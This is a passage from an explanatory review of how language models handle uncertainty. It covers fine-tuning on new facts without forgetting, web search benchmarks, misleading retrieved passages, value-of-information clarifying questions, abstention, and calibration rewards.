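| Changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary | About 91% |

In self-distillation, the developer first trains the model briefly on known facts and freezes a copy. The developer then trains the model on all the facts, penalizing it whenever its output probabilities move away from the copy's. Changing only the attention layers also protects old knowledge, but the model learns almost nothing new, so this method suits a developer who only wants to change the style or format of the answers.

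The damage seems to come from interference between similar facts. After the model learned that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the invented names with random strings, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. If the model had run out of storage space, it would have forgotten facts in both cases.

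Self-distillation also worked on ordinary instruction data. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from a public dataset lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes the simpler remedy of adding a small number of known facts late in training.

Kaplan and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Their results therefore show that developers can add facts with little forgetting, but not that a fine-tuned model stops inventing answers to questions it could never answer.

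### Search

Web search supplies facts without changing the model's parameters, and users can often turn it on themselves. The current version of *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports August 2026 tests of four models with and without their providers' built-in web search. The tests used 783 questions about facts from before the models' training cutoffs and 288 about facts that had changed since.

| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, search | Changed facts, search | Changed facts, fixed search procedure |
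|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Search raised accuracy on older facts by 14 to 33 points, even though the training data may well have contained many of them. On changed facts, the models did much better with a fixed procedure, which always ran a Google search and gave them a summary of the top two results, than with built-in search, which let them decide whether to look something up. With built-in search, they did not search for 6% to 12.5% of the changed facts and got all of those questions wrong. These missed searches do not explain the whole gap, because even with all of those questions answered correctly, every model would still have scored lower than with the fixed procedure. In a sample of the other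 errors, the usual causes were badly worded searches and poor sources.

Kale also reports that search made the models' stated confidence less accurate. GPT-5-mini's calibration error on older facts rose from 10 to 27 points, which Kale attributes to overconfidence. But if the model is right 84.6% of the time, overconfidence can account for at most 15.4 points of that error. Either the model was also underconfident about many right answers, or the accuracy and calibration figures cover different questions, so the result needs checking.

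Whether a model searches depends on more than whether it lacks the knowledge to answer. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and 200 about news from two days in November 2025. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the general ones. With search, accuracy on the news questions rose from 37% to 83% for GPT-5 mini and from 24% to 83% for Grok 4 Fast. Mistral Small searched for 39 of 191 news questions, although it answered 38 of those 39 correctly.

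More than half of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", but only one general question did. Without such a clue, a score for searching and then answering correctly fell from about 0.84 to below 0.6 for both GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast. "When was Adam Kalai born?" contains no such clue, so a model might answer from memory when it should search. The study was small, ran each question once and gave different products different instructions, so its comparison between companies is less reliable than its finding about wording.

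Search also costs money. Kale puts the fee at about one US cent per question, which excludes the cost of processing the pages returned. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) found that search raised accuracy on look-up questions by an average of 25 points across three models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, search multiplied the cost by 538 for a gain of 5.6 points.

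### Documents that mislead

Many retrieved documents point to a wrong answer. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each of about 5,000 questions and had two language models judge them. With their main retrieval program, 28.9% of the passages were misleading. A weaker program returned fewer misleading passages (20.3%), perhaps because a passage has to be on the right topic to mislead.

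Llama-3.1-8B was slightly more certain when given a misleading passage. The entropy of its first answer token averaged 1.22 nats, compared with 1.33 for other passages. When the researchers chose the passage that gave the lowest entropy, they picked a misleading one 30.3% of the time, slightly more often than by chance. This rule still produced better answers than using the passage that the retrieval program ranked first. Low entropy may help to exclude irrelevant passages, but it doesn't show that a passage is true. Adding a short instruction developed by reinforcement learning lowered the share of misleading choices to 26.0%.

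A misleading document can also override knowledge that a model already has. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 only on questions they could answer without help. As the share of misleading documents grew, the models' accuracy fell steadily and their confidence in wrong answers rose.

Lower uncertainty is still a good sign on average. *URAG* (2026) compared retrieval methods over ten datasets and found that the more accurate methods usually left less uncertainty, with a correlation of −0.76. A developer can use such averages to choose a retrieval method, but a user with one confident answer based on one document has much less evidence and would do better to look for a second, independent source. Documents that lack the answer are also a problem, since the models in *Sufficient Context* (2024) often answered wrongly instead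 of declining.

### Asking the user

When a question is ambiguous, like the one about the Harry Potter film, only the user has the missing information. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore argue that developers cannot train this uncertainty away. Training can still teach a model when and what to ask. They accept that examples of past conversations may be enough for standard tasks such as filling in a form, but warn that a model trained this way may ask for something the user has already said.

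A model can use expected information gain to choose which clarifying question to ask. *CLAIM* (2026) drafts several questions, simulates the user's replies and picks the question that most reduces the entropy of the answers. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model for information gain during training. The model asked more useful questions than when it was rewarded only for the final result, without asking them much more often.

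Information gain does not measure how much a mistake matters or how much a question annoys the user. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so a clarifying question would remove 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Suppose also that the right response is worth 1 point, the wrong one is worth nothing, and a question loses points for annoying the user. Responding at once is worth 0.7 points on average, so asking first is better if it loses less than 0.3 points. But if a single response would be worth 0.95 points under either meaning, asking first is better only if it loses less than 0.05 points, although the question would still remove 0.88 bits.

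Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into a system called REVOIR. It works in three steps:

1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and gives each one a weight.
2. The system simulates the user's replies to possible questions, and estimates how good its response would be after each reply.
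3. It asks if the expected improvement is worth more than the cost of asking. Otherwise it acts.

REVOIR was tested on household tasks in which a simulated user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, which satisfied 44%. It also did about 6 points better than a system that asked at every opportunity. On ambiguous factual questions, a version that used information gain instead was about as accurate as REVOIR but asked more questions.

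REVOIR also asked fewer questions when the user could correct a wrong response, since a correction provides the same information. By contrast, ordinary reasoning models that spent more effort on a task asked fewer questions without consistently giving better answers. All the users in these tests were language models, which keep answering questions and have clear goals. REVOIR also plans only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together.

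### Managing uncertainty without removing it

A model can avoid many errors by declining to answer, without knowing any more. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of declining to answer.

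*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model with 3 billion parameters to decline questions that have no answer and to explain what is missing. The model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions but answered the rest, nearly a third, when it should have declined. Of the answerable questions, it answered 57.2% correctly and 22.4% incorrectly, and declined 20.4%. The final stage of training improved most of these figures but slightly increased false refusals. Whether this balance is acceptable depends on the use. A wrong drug dose is worse than a refusal, but someone brainstorming shop names may prefer a bad suggestion to none.

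Training a model to abstain can also change its answers, which makes the benefit of abstention look larger than it is. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) separates the two effects. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a method withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. Of the 70 answers left, 16 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 40% to 22.9% without adding any right answers. If training also corrects five of the remaining answers and spoils two, the user gets three more right answers and the error rate falls to 18.6%.

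*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evaluations in which current models were poor at abstaining and fine-tuning made them worse. A developer who fine-tunes a model on new facts should therefore check how it handles questions it still cannot answer.

Recalibration changes a model's stated confidence but not its answers. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that fine-tuning on about 1,000 graded answers gave better confidence estimates than prompting or repeated sampling. A developer can grade that many, but such estimates often get worse when the questions differ from those used in fine-tuning.

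Rewards for calibrated confidence need careful design. Under CALIBER's squared reward, a model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average by stating 70% confidence and 0.70 by stating 100%. If the reward used the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of its square, the model would average 0.58 by stating 70% and 0.70 by stating 100%, so training would encourage overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that some recently proposed rewards do not make accurate confidence the best policy.

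Rewarding only calibration has another flaw, because a model can earn the maximum reward by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore adds a reward for correct answers. This added reward can train a model to make better use of what it has learned, but it cannot supply a birthday that is missing from the training data.

### Who can do what

The three sources of uncertainty call for different measures from different people:

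| Source | Who lacks the knowledge | What the developer can do | What the user can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters that the training data leaves open | The model | Add text that contains the missing facts, fine-tune with protection against forgetting, provide search | Supply a reliable document, switch on search, compare several models | Facts that no accessible source records, and errors that the sources share |
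| Undisclosed training data | The user, and sometimes the developer | Publish the data, or let users or auditors search it | Choose a model with open data, or check the answer elsewhere | Whether the model learned a text that was in the data |
| Inputs that differ from those in training | The model, and often the user, who cannot tell what is unfamiliar | Collect and label examples from actual use, retest the model and its confidence scores | Rephrase the question, state the date or other context, check the answer | Changes that nobody has noticed yet |

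Users can do least about undisclosed data. The rules in the EU and California require only summaries, and membership tests provide little evidence of whether a model was trained on a particular text. A user who only wants Kalai's birthday can look it up in a reliable record. But users need the data itself to answer questions such as whether a company trained on their writing or whether a benchmark score reflects memorization.

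Some uncertainty about parameters needs no remedy. Learning the order of Rügamer's interchangeable neurons would not change any answer. But when plausible parameter settings give different birthdays for the same person, the uncertainty affects the answer a user gets. A developer with a limited budget for new data should spend it where plausible models disagree about answers. The developer should also look for facts that all the models lack, because disagreement does not reveal those.

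### Do users need an account of the sources?

Most people who ask a chatbot a question want the right answer and do not care whether an error came from the parameters or from an unfamiliar input. If better models with good search tools nearly always answered correctly, explaining the sources of uncertainty would matter little. Kale's results give this objection some support, because a procedure that always searched did better on changed facts than models that judged for themselves when to search.

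But every one of those questions required a search, and the test's designer knew that in advance. A chatbot gets a mixture of questions, and a score that only ranks likely errors is not enough to determine whether it should ask the user, search, decline or check a calculation. If it doesn't know Kalai's birthday, for example, asking the user is pointless, because that is what the user wants to know. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that already use uncertainty to decide when to call a tool or look for information.

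The system therefore needs to identify the source of uncertainty, even if the user is never told. Kirchhof and colleagues add that this does not require the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic", and recommend starting from the practical task. A developer who wants a chatbot to abstain at the right time can combine whatever scores work, without deciding which kind of uncertainty each one measures.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that models are becoming more capable and better calibrated, but argue that larger models won't make the problem disappear, because people will go on making ambiguous requests and some knowledge is rarely written down. Their own method is limited because someone has to think of a possible source of uncertainty before the system can test for it, and collecting the documents or user replies for the test may take more effort than the answer is worth.
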